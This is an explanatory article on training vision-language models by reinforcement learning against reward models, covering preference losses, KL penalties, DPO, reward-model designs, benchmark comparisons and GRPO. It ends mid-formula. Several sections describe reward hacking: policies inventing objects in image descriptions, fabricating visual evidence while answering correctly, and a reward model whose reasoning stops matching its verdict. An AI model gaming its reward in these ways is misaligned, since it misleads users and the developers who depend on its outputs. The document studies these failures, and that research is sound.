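# Training Vision-Language Models by Reinforcement Learning against a Reward Model: Gains and Reward Exploitation

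## What does it mean to train a vision-language model against a reward model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by joining an image encoder to a language model and training the combined model on questions about pictures, paired with good answers. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One kind of scorer is a reward model, a second model trained on preferences to take the place of a human judge.

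Researchers worked the method out on text first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it to versions of GPT-3. A year later Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, carried it over to images with a model named LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first large multimodal model trained this way. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

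A vision-language model might be given a photo of a kitchen table with a bowl of oranges and a blue mug on it, along with the request "Describe this photo." It might answer, "Morning light falls across a rustic kitchen table, where a bowl of ripe oranges sits beside a blue mug and a folded newspaper." This reads well, but there is no newspaper in the photo. It might instead answer, "A bowl of oranges and a blue mug on a wooden table," which is dull but correct. The reward model scores both answers, and training makes the vision-language model more likely to produce answers like the one with the higher score.

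### From two answers to a training signal

Given the photo and the request, a VLM assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one, piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, is called the policy. Before training, the policy might produce the newspaper answer and the plain answer about equally often, and training changes those odds.

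Preference pairs determine which way to change them. An annotator, either a person or another model, sees the photo, the request and both answers, and marks one answer as better. What "better" means depends on the instructions. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers to put honesty first by choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image does not support), and to weigh helpfulness only if both answers had none. Under that rule, the plain answer wins. An annotator who had looser instructions or was in a hurry could easily pick the answer with the newspaper. These comparisons are fairly cheap (the same group collected 10,000 for $3,000), but nobody can buy one for every answer a model produces over a whole training run.

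Hence the reward model. In its simplest form it takes the photo, the request and one answer, and outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt with its image and $y$ the answer. (Other designs write out a judgment, or score several answers together.) Its own training uses the pairs. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

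$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, a score of 3.2 for the plain answer is informative only when compared with the newspaper answer's score.

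Once there is a reward model, the training loop can run without people. The training program takes a photo and a request, samples several answers (called rollouts) from the current policy, and scores them with the reward model. It then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make the better-scoring rollouts more likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. For example, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained a reward model on 436,000 preference samples and used it to fine-tune Molmo2-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters, on 50,000 open-ended prompts. They trained the policy for 500 steps with four rollouts per prompt, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with those of the others for the same prompt.

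### What the training maximises

Most work of this kind shares one objective, which Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Generative RLHF-V*, set out for VLMs in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The expected reward is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ gives to prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. If that were the whole objective, the ideal policy would always give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

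The rest of the formula penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two differ by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy now gives. It is zero if the two agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that the reference model would give the newspaper answer one time in a hundred and the policy now gives it one time in five. The logarithm of that twentyfold increase is about 3.0. Yang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which would make the penalty for the newspaper answer 0.15 reward points. The shift may still be worthwhile if that answer scores more than 0.15 above its rivals.

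The KL penalty serves two purposes. It helps keep the policy coherent, since a policy that drifts too far from its starting point can stop producing sensible text. It also guards against errors in the reward model. InstructGPT's developers added a KL penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model." A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, mostly of the sort that existing models write. Its scores far outside that range are extrapolations, and the penalty keeps the policy closer to that range.

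How much protection does this give? The objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. So if the reference model finds the two kitchen answers equally likely, their odds under the ideal policy are the exponential of the score gap divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$ a gap of 0.1 in favour of the newspaper answer gives odds of about 7 to 1. A gap of 0.5 gives about 22,000 to 1. Training runs generally stop well short of this optimum, but it is where they are heading, and the arithmetic makes the limits of the penalty plain. It slows the policy down without any regard to whether the reward model was right. An honest improvement pays the same price as an invented newspaper.

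In practice, developers choose $\beta$ by trial and error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of text models, used a fixed value of 0.05 but found that runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better at 0.0325. Lowering the value did not help runs with smaller reward models. The paper explains that better reward models are harder to over-optimise, so the policy can safely move further from its starting point.

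### Why the reward has to be learned

Some questions about images can be scored without a reward model. If the prompt is a bar chart and the question is how many units a firm sold in March, a few lines of code can compare the policy's answer with the known figure. A reward computed by a rule instead of a learned scorer is called a verifiable reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists simplicity and stability among the advantages of methods without a trained reward model, and lack of generality among their drawbacks.

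A photo of a kitchen table can be described well in thousands of ways, so a rule that required a match with one description would mark nearly all the other good ones wrong. The same is true of advice, such as when someone sends a picture of a wilting houseplant and asks what to do. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that rules work well for logical reasoning and factual judgments, but that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are hard to express as a formula. A learned reward is an attempt to score these qualities. Wu lists its main drawbacks as expensive preference data, overfitting, bias, and the possibility that the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

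Verifiable rewards can be exploited too, because a rule covers only what it was written to check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess with made-up reasoning scores as high as careful work. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chart question on which the policy gave the right answer and received a high reward, but fabricated the visual evidence. Many hand-written rewards don't check the answer at all, only whether certain keywords are present or the format is correct. Such rules are useful in experiments because the experimenter can see exactly what is rewarded, but results obtained with them don't necessarily apply to learned reward models, whose errors are harder to locate.

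### Training on the pairs directly

There is also a way to use preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO for short, and it starts from the same objective. The exact solution above expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. Turned around, it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

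The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what is left into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

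For the kitchen photo, where the plain answer is marked as better, lowering this loss makes the plain answer more likely relative to the newspaper answer, with each measured against its probability under the reference model. The loss still includes the reference model, so the KL constraint remains. But the training program doesn't generate rollouts or score new text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the procedure looks much like ordinary supervised learning. It is also considerably simpler to run.

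The most important difference here is which answers the policy learns from. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. If the policy begins adding wine glasses to kitchen tables halfway through training, and no pair happens to penalise that, nothing in the data corrects it. A reward model scores the policy's new answers, including those with invented wine glasses. This helps if the reward model detects the error, but otherwise training repeatedly reinforces it. DPO is not obviously exempt either. The paper that introduced it left open how over-optimisation would appear under DPO, and whether a slight drop in performance in one of its own experiments was an example. Researchers use both approaches with VLMs.

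### Reward exploitation, and how it differs from noise

The score that training raises is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a quality that the developers care about but cannot measure directly at scale. Reward exploitation, more often called reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality, or while making it worse. For example, suppose a reward model scores descriptions higher when they mention one more plausible object. If the policy learns to add newspapers and wine glasses to every description, the average reward rises while the descriptions get worse.

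In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 point against 0), but less true reward (1 against 2). They prove that if every possible stochastic policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two reward functions is constant. This is a strong result about what can happen, but it does not establish how likely a given training run is to get there, and they call their definitions conservative. A more useful practical warning is the pattern they describe from earlier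 experiments, in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward falls as the proxy keeps rising.

Random noise in the reward makes training less efficient, but the answers can still improve. If a reward model scores the plain answer a little too high for one photo and a little too low for the next, with no pattern connected to what the answers contain, the errors pull the policy in no common direction over thousands of prompts. The extra-object error, by contrast, has the same sign on every photo, and the policy can produce the feature that triggers it whenever it describes anything, so each update reinforces the last. An error with a consistent direction is called a blind spot. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they define hacking as optimisation that systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score well but are actually worse.

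The distinction between random errors and blind spots is not sharp. A scalar reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time, so an error that looks random across a thousand photos is repeatable on any one of them, and a policy that trains on that photo often enough could learn to exploit it. A blind spot is worse because it generalises across photos.

Telling exploitation from ordinary weakness takes some care, since a model may have failed in the same way before reinforcement learning began. Yao and colleagues selected the answers whose reward had risen above that of the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and counted how many of those a much larger VLM, acting as judge, classed as reward hacking. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and the hand-written reward heavily favoured refusal. For a policy with 2 billion parameters,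 the judge classed 42.6% of all answers as hacking, and the share was higher among those whose reward had risen. Noise alone would not produce that association. The measure does not check whether the starting model's answer had the same fault, so it can't show by itself that training created the failures. The judge's direct comparison of the two models, in which the trained one scored 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale, is better evidence for that.

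### What images add

Without the photo of the kitchen table, both descriptions are grammatical and plausible, and the one with the newspaper is better written. A scorer with enough general knowledge may catch a text model's false claim about the world, but general knowledge can't establish whether there was a newspaper on this particular table. An answer about an image can be fluent and detailed but false, so the scorer needs to process the image to detect the error.

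Reward models for VLMs receive the image as input, but they may not use it well. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. They attributed this to having initialised it from the same kind of fine-tuned VLM that was producing the hallucinations. This arrangement is still common. Yang and colleagues, for example, started both their main reward model and their policy from Molmo2-4B. The reward model then learned from a large set of preferences, but both models could still share Molmo2-4B's perceptual weaknesses.

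The errors can be basic. Sun and colleagues show a picture of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, along with a question about the rider's gender. One VLM without reinforcement learning answered that the rider was a woman, and another that the rider was a man. They also noticed that models tend to become wordier after RLHF, which human readers and automated judges may well like. When models described pictures, longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations, since every extra detail is another claim that the image may not support.

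## How does a multimodal reward model score an answer?

Most reward models for images are VLMs with one part changed or added. The image encoder turns the photo of the kitchen table into a series of vectors, which go into the language model with the request and the answer. The language model then produces another vector, called a hidden state, for each position in the sequence. In an ordinary VLM, a final component called the word-prediction head converts the latest hidden state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A reward model instead outputs a judgment of the answer, which can be a number computed from a hidden state, a written assessment, or both.

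### One number per answer

A scalar reward model has a scoring head in place of the word-prediction head. The scoring head is a small network that turns one hidden state into one number. To score the newspaper answer, the program feeds in the photo, the request and that answer, and applies the scoring head to the hidden state at the answer's last token. It uses the last token because these language models use causal attention, in which each position can't draw on later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole answer. The program scores the plain answer in a separate run.

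In training, the loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose that early in training the plain answer scores 1.2 and the newspaper answer scores 1.7, but the annotator preferred the plain one. The gap $r_w - r_l$ is −0.5, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. The update raises the plain answer's score and lowers the newspaper answer's score, each with a strength of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Once the plain answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and the strength is only 0.12. So training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. These include pairs that a careless annotator mislabelled, and the better the reward model is, the more strongly such a pair moves its scores in the wrong direction.

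This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. In *BaseReward*, a design study of multimodal reward models, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the level by adding a penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. Accuracy fell as they increased the penalty, and they left it out. They also tried dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length to counter a bias towards long answers, but saw no improvement.

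Scalar models run quickly because they generate no text. This also means that a developer who sees the newspaper answer score 1.7 gets no explanation for the score.

### A critique, then a number

*MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a model, usually called MM-RLHF-Reward, that has both kinds of head. Given the photo, the request and the newspaper answer, it first writes a critique $c$, such as "the photo contains no newspaper". The scoring head then computes $r(x, y, c)$ from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The training loss is the sum of two terms, one for matching the critiques that human annotators supplied and one for scoring the preferred answer in each pair higher.

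The critique describes the error in words before the scoring head produces a number, and people can read it afterwards. But if the critique praises the morning light and misses the newspaper, the scoring head receives misleading text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call a poorly trained critic a bottleneck for this reason. The design is also slower, because ranking four answers takes eight runs of the model, four to write critiques and four to score.

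### A written verdict

A generative reward model keeps the word-prediction head and has no scoring head. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name. (Yi-Fan Zhang is the first author of both this paper and *BaseReward*.) The model's prompt contains the request and both kitchen descriptions, labelled 1 and 2. The model writes a side-by-side analysis and ends with a single digit for the better description, with no ties allowed.

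Other generative models use different formats. The model in *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) can either rate a single answer or compare two. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnifiedReward-Think, which rates each answer on several dimensions, such as factual correctness and clarity, and adds up the ratings before it picks a winner. This procedure is meant to make the verdict follow from the reasoning before it.

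Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, but a pairwise reward model only judges which of two answers is better. The usual solution is to compare every pair of answers and score each answer by the number of comparisons it wins. With four answers, this takes six comparisons. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues used R1-Reward to score eight rollouts per prompt, they ran every pair in both orders. They report that R1-Reward is highly sensitive to the order of the two answers, so running each pair only once would have been risky. Each prompt therefore took 56 comparisons, each with its own written analysis, whereas a scalar model needs eight short runs.

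Yang and colleagues used a benchmark of human rankings to compare choosing the best of four answers by tournament with choosing it directly. GPT-5 chose the top-ranked answer 87.1% of the time by tournament and 87.5% directly. R1-Reward dropped from 58.8% by tournament to 40.0% directly, probably because it was trained only on pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

Written verdicts also vary from one run to the next, so developers can sample several and take a majority vote. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known preference, 15 votes raised R1-Reward's accuracy from 71.9% to 76.5%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 samples was correct for nearly every pair. Random guessing would produce the same result, because with only two possible verdicts, 15 coin flips would include the correct one 99.997% of the time. The finding therefore doesn't support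 their suggestion that the model could in principle classify every pair correctly.

### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

R1-Reward is itself trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is the reward model, the prompt is a pair of answers, and each rollout is an analysis with a verdict. Every training pair already has a label, so a rule can check the verdict, which makes most of the reward verifiable.

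To train a model to produce such analyses, Zhang, Lu and colleagues first gave GPT-4o about 200,000 labelled pairs, with up to three attempts at each to reach the labelled verdict. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, on GPT-4o's analyses with supervised learning. For the reinforcement learning stage, they kept only the pairs on which GPT-4o had failed at the first attempt, since these were likely to be harder to judge.

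A reward for correct verdicts alone led to a familiar problem. The model would sometimes argue that answer 2 was better and then output 1. When the label happened to be 1, the rule rewarded this, and the analysis became increasingly disconnected from the verdict. The researchers therefore had another VLM check whether the two agreed, and combined the parts as follows:

$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

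Each part of the reward is 0 or 1. A correct verdict in the right format earns 2.0 if the analysis supports it and 1.5 if not. A wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.5, even if the analysis supports it. If the consistency bonus were a separate term, a wrong verdict with a consistent analysis would earn 1.0, and the model might learn to be consistent at the expense of being right. A learned component checks consistency, so the reward is not purely rule-based.

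Training was also unstable. Each verdict on a pair is either right or wrong, and late in training nearly all verdicts in a batch are right. Reinforcement learning programs commonly convert rewards into advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If 255 verdicts are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16 and dominates the update. The researchers' modified algorithm, StableReinforce, prevents this by setting any advantage beyond three standard deviations to zero, although in this extreme case it also discards the only mistake in the batch. StableReinforce also caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 1,000. In one of the researchers' examples, that ratio had reached about 20,000.

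On VL-RewardBench, the model scored 64.8% after the supervised stage and 71.9% after reinforcement learning. Without the advantage filter, the final score was 69.0%, and without the cap it was 67.4%. Reinforce++, the standard algorithm used as the starting point, collapsed around step 150 and produced garbled text.

Wang, Li and colleagues took a similar route with UnifiedReward-Think, starting from an existing reward model that scored 67.5% on the same benchmark. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning lowered the score slightly, to 66.9%. Fine-tuning on the model's own analyses, keeping only those that reached the right verdict, raised the score to 72.1%, and GRPO on the pairs the model still got wrong raised it to 73.8%. The finished model still scored 73.1% when it gave its verdict without writing any reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to have been useful mainly during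 training, and skipping it afterwards removes the slow part of using such a model.

### Several answers in one pass

All of these designs process the photo again for every answer or pair. The multi-response reward model that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 avoids this by joining the photo, the request and all $N$ answers into one sequence, with a separator token between answers, and processing it once. It then applies the same scoring head to the hidden state at the last token of each answer, so four kitchen descriptions get four scores.

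The loss is a cross-entropy over the scores, which treats scoring as a choice among $N$ options:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(r_{\text{best}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(r_i)}$$

With two answers, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(r_{\text{best}})$ gives $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, so the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. With four, suppose the annotators prefer the plain answer, which scores 2.0, and the others score 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The plain answer's share is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. The update pushes its score up with a strength of 0.40 and pushes the other scores down with the same total strength, mostly the runner-up's. The loss does not depend on how the annotators ranked the other three answers. Yang and colleagues also tried a loss that uses the full ranking, and the resulting model's average accuracy over six benchmarks was one point lower (63.8% against 64.8%). Nearly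 all of that difference came from VL-RewardBench, so it is weak evidence that rankings are unhelpful.

Because of causal attention, the model can compare an answer only with the answers before it. If the plain answer comes before the newspaper answer, the model can use the plain answer when scoring the newspaper answer, including the fact that the plain one mentions no newspaper. If the order is reversed, the model scores the newspaper answer without that information. The first answer gets exactly the score it would have received alone. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers at random during training so that the model doesn't learn that a certain position tends to win, but the asymmetry remains in each run. Unlike an ordinary scalar model's score, an answer's score here can change with its position and the other answers in its group, so it is meaningful only within that group.

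Scoring answers together saves more time when more of the input is visual. Scoring four answers together took up to 3.9 times less time than scoring them separately for videos, and about half the time for images. The average video input had 12,539 tokens and the average image input had 2,636, so the answers account for a larger share of the computation with images. On a sample of 30 videos, the time per video stayed nearly constant as the number of answers rose from 2 to 16, but the tests measured accuracy only up to four answers. A scalar model could recover some of this speed by storing and reusing the computation for the shared photo, so speed alone is not a decisive reason to score answers together.

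Yang and colleagues trained a multi-response and a scalar model on the same 73,000 samples and compared their average accuracy on six benchmarks. With Molmo2-4B as the backbone (the VLM that the reward model starts from), the multi-response model scored 64.8% and the scalar model 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B the gap was much smaller, 65.1% to 63.0%, and the scalar model was ahead on three of the six benchmarks. The 65.1% also matches the figure in the paper's main results, so it is not entirely clear that both Qwen models were trained on the same amount of data.

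### Comparing designs on equal terms

Published reward models differ in training data, backbone and design, so their benchmark scores are weak evidence of which design is best. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of design by using the same 200,000 pairs from the R1-Reward project and the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, throughout, though their R1-Reward figures are taken from that project's published results. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model picks the answer labeled as better in the benchmark, and guessing gives about 50%.

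| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.5 | 75.6 | 70.0 |
| Critique, then score | 63.9 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Generative, verdict only | 69.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Generative with reasoning, supervised stage only | 72.5 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| R1-Reward | 82.2 | 71.4 | 76.8 |

(The paper prints an overall figure of 60.4 for the critique-based model, which does not match its own two averages. The table gives their mean.)

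R1-Reward has the best mean score, although it leads the scalar model by almost 18 points on Multimodal RewardBench and trails it by 4 on the other benchmark. About 70% of that lead comes from two categories, safety (99.6% against 42.9%) and coding (79.6% against 49.3%). Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model could catch up if its training data covered these subjects. Their later experiments support this for safety, where a scalar model trained only on Tulu-3, a set of text preferences, reached 94.7%. No dataset they tried raised the coding score above 57.2%.

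They chose the scalar design for the rest of their work, partly because it takes little enough compute to use inside a reinforcement learning run. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but it isn't evidence that scalar models judge better.

The critique-based model did worst among the trained designs. The researchers point out that it learned from critiques written by GPT-4o, while the original MM-RLHF-Reward learned from human ones and did slightly better. That is true on Multimodal RewardBench, where the original scored 67.1%, but on VL-RewardBench it scored only 51.0%, well below the model trained on GPT-4o's critiques. The quality of the critiques therefore can't fully explain the differences. The original also had a different backbone and was trained on less data.

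The discrepancy between the two Zhang papers is larger. *R1-Reward* reports 56.4% accuracy on VL-RewardBench for a scalar baseline trained on the same 200,000 pairs with the same backbone. *BaseReward* reports 76.5% for what appears to be the same setup, and neither paper explains the 20-point gap. The gap matters because *R1-Reward* uses its baseline to argue that comparing answers side by side is better than scoring them separately, and the higher figure would reverse that result on this benchmark. The lower figure is probably the anomaly, since Yang and colleagues list two other scalar models, Skywork-VL-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward, at 69.0% and 70.0%. One possible cause is insufficient tuning of the baseline.

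The scoring head is unlikely to be the cause, since Zhang, Yang and colleagues varied it and accuracy on VL-RewardBench stayed between 69.1% and 76.5%. The best head, at 76.5%, had two layers with a SiLU activation (a smooth nonlinear function) between them. A single linear layer scored 71.2%, three layers 71.4%, four 69.1% and five 73.5%, an erratic pattern that suggests a fair amount of noise. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has only 170 pairs, two layers with no activation between them scored almost 3 points higher than one layer. This also suggests noise, because two such layers can compute nothing that one can't. Yang and colleagues also found the two-layer SiLU head best, but by less than a point over a linear one, so it is a sensible default with a small effect.

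Larger backbones raised accuracy only modestly. The average across three multimodal benchmarks was 77.9% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 80.2% with the 7-billion-parameter version and 81.1% with the 32-billion-parameter version. The final BaseReward model uses the 7-billion-parameter version, the two-layer head, the plain Bradley–Terry loss and 2.8 million preference pairs.

Yang and colleagues cite this work but leave BaseReward out of their main comparison, in which their own multi-response model comes first. The reported scores are close on the three benchmarks that both papers use: 82.2% for the multi-response model against 80.9% for BaseReward on VL-RewardBench, 73.2% against 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, and 92.4% against 91.8% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The multi-response model's efficiency is a better argument for it than its lead of about a point, since it has only 4 billion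 parameters and used less than a sixth as much training data as BaseReward.

### Who decides which answer is better?

A reward model learns its preferences from labelled pairs of answers, and the labeller is often another AI model. Just over half of the roughly 200,000 pairs used to train R1-Reward come from MM-RLHF, which human annotators labelled. The rest come from sources including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V, which AI models labelled, and WildVision, which records human votes. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) notes that the LLaVA-Critic data was also created with AI assistance. LLaVA-Critic, RLAIF-V and VLFeedback together supply about 82% of the samples with images in the training set of Yang and colleagues, while MM-RLHF and WildVision supply about 10%.

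AI labels make these volumes affordable, but they pass on the labelling model's mistakes. If that model tends to miss it when an answer mentions a newspaper that isn't in the image, a reward model trained on its preference pairs will learn to miss it too, and more pairs from the same source won't correct the error.

Human labels can contradict each other. For a video benchmark, Yang and colleagues gathered about 94,000 comparisons from 1,116 crowdworkers. Many formed cycles, in which answer A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because scores always put answers in an order. To get consistent rankings, the researchers had to drop about 22% of the links in the combined graph of preferences. Some cycles are noise, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for. Others may arise because people weigh accuracy and style differently.

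Many of the pairs have no image. Text-only preferences make up 48% of the samples in Yang and colleagues' training set and about a fifth of the pairs in BaseReward's. They are surprisingly useful. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained separate scalar models on different datasets, one trained only on text pairs averaged 71.5% on the three multimodal benchmarks, while one trained on two million multimodal pairs from the MMPR dataset averaged 64.0%.

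The scores by category are more informative than these averages. On pairs that test for hallucination, the models trained only on text scored between 57.6% and 62.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on RLAIF-V scored 92.4%, and the one trained on MMPR scored 95.5%. On pairs that test general preference, those two models scored 49.2% and 49.8%, no better than guessing, while the text-trained models scored between 57.3% and 65.6%. BaseReward, trained on both kinds of data, scored 92.2% on hallucination and 65.0% on general preference.

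## How does a score become a change in the model?

A learning algorithm uses the scores to update the policy's parameters. Many recent experiments on VLMs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematics model. GRPO compares each answer's score only with those of the other answers in its group, so it has odd effects when the scores are wrong or nearly equal.

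### One step of GRPO

Suppose the training program samples four descriptions of the kitchen table from the current policy. The reward model gives 2 to the one with the newspaper, 1 to each of two plain ones, and 0 to one that mistakes the oranges for apples. The program then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, here in the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives:

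$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $N$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. For the four descriptions, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The program changes the policy's parameters to make each token of the newspaper answer more likely, and each token of the apples answer less likely, given the photo, the request and the tokens before it. The two plain answers have advantages of 0, so they have no direct effect on the update.

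Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a single answer reinforces or discourages "blue mug" and "newspaper" equally. Training treats them differently only over many prompts. If mugs appear in both high-scoring and low-scoring answers, the increases and decreases in the probability of "mug" roughly cancel. But if answers with an invented object keep scoring above their group's average, the increases add up.

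Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged. This suits reward models trained on preference pairs, because their scores have no fixed overall level. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) also describes the group comparison as a natural match for the way reward models are trained. Because the advantages depend only on differences between scores, the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all score the same.

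The update often changes only part of the model. Yang and colleagues froze the image encoder during GRPO, and the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice for a VLM with 10 billion parameters. The language model can then learn to use the encoder's output better, but the encoder itself doesn't improve.

### Three groups of scores

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores, as three groups of four rewards show:

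| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1.02, 1.01, 1.01, 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.00707 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

(Some programs compute the standard deviation with $N-1$ in place of $N$, which makes all these advantages about 13% smaller.)

The first two groups produce the same update, although the reward model's scores differ clearly in one and only slightly in the other. A trivial or random difference in scores therefore changes the model as much as a large one. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation for numerical stability, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, but this shrinks the advantages noticeably only when the scores are almost identical. With a constant of 0.0001, the top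 advantage in the second group would still be 1.39.

Random differences of this size mainly slow learning, but a small consistent bias is more serious. If a reward model added only 0.01 for each extra plausible object in an answer, the bias would be hard to notice in a list of scores. But whenever the answers in a group were otherwise equal, GRPO would amplify that 0.01 into a full-sized update towards inventing objects.

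In the third group, the reward model has badly over-scored one answer. That answer's advantage is 1.73, and would still be 1.73 if its score were 500, because the largest possible advantage in a group of $N$ is $\sqrt{N-1}$. This limits how much one extreme score can harm the model in one step. But the update also makes the three other answers less likely, even if they are good descriptions. Once three of the four answers contain the error, the rewards are 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the largest penalty, an advantage of −1.73, goes to the only answer without it.

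Developers can remove some near-ties before training. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance scored several answers to each candidate prompt and dropped the prompt if the best score was too close to the average. ByteDance trained this VLM with a different algorithm, but the filter would also work with GRPO. The filter uses answers that other models wrote before training, so near-ties can still appear later as the policy's answers become more alike.

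### Limits on each update

The full GRPO objective adds two restraints. For one prompt, the program maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

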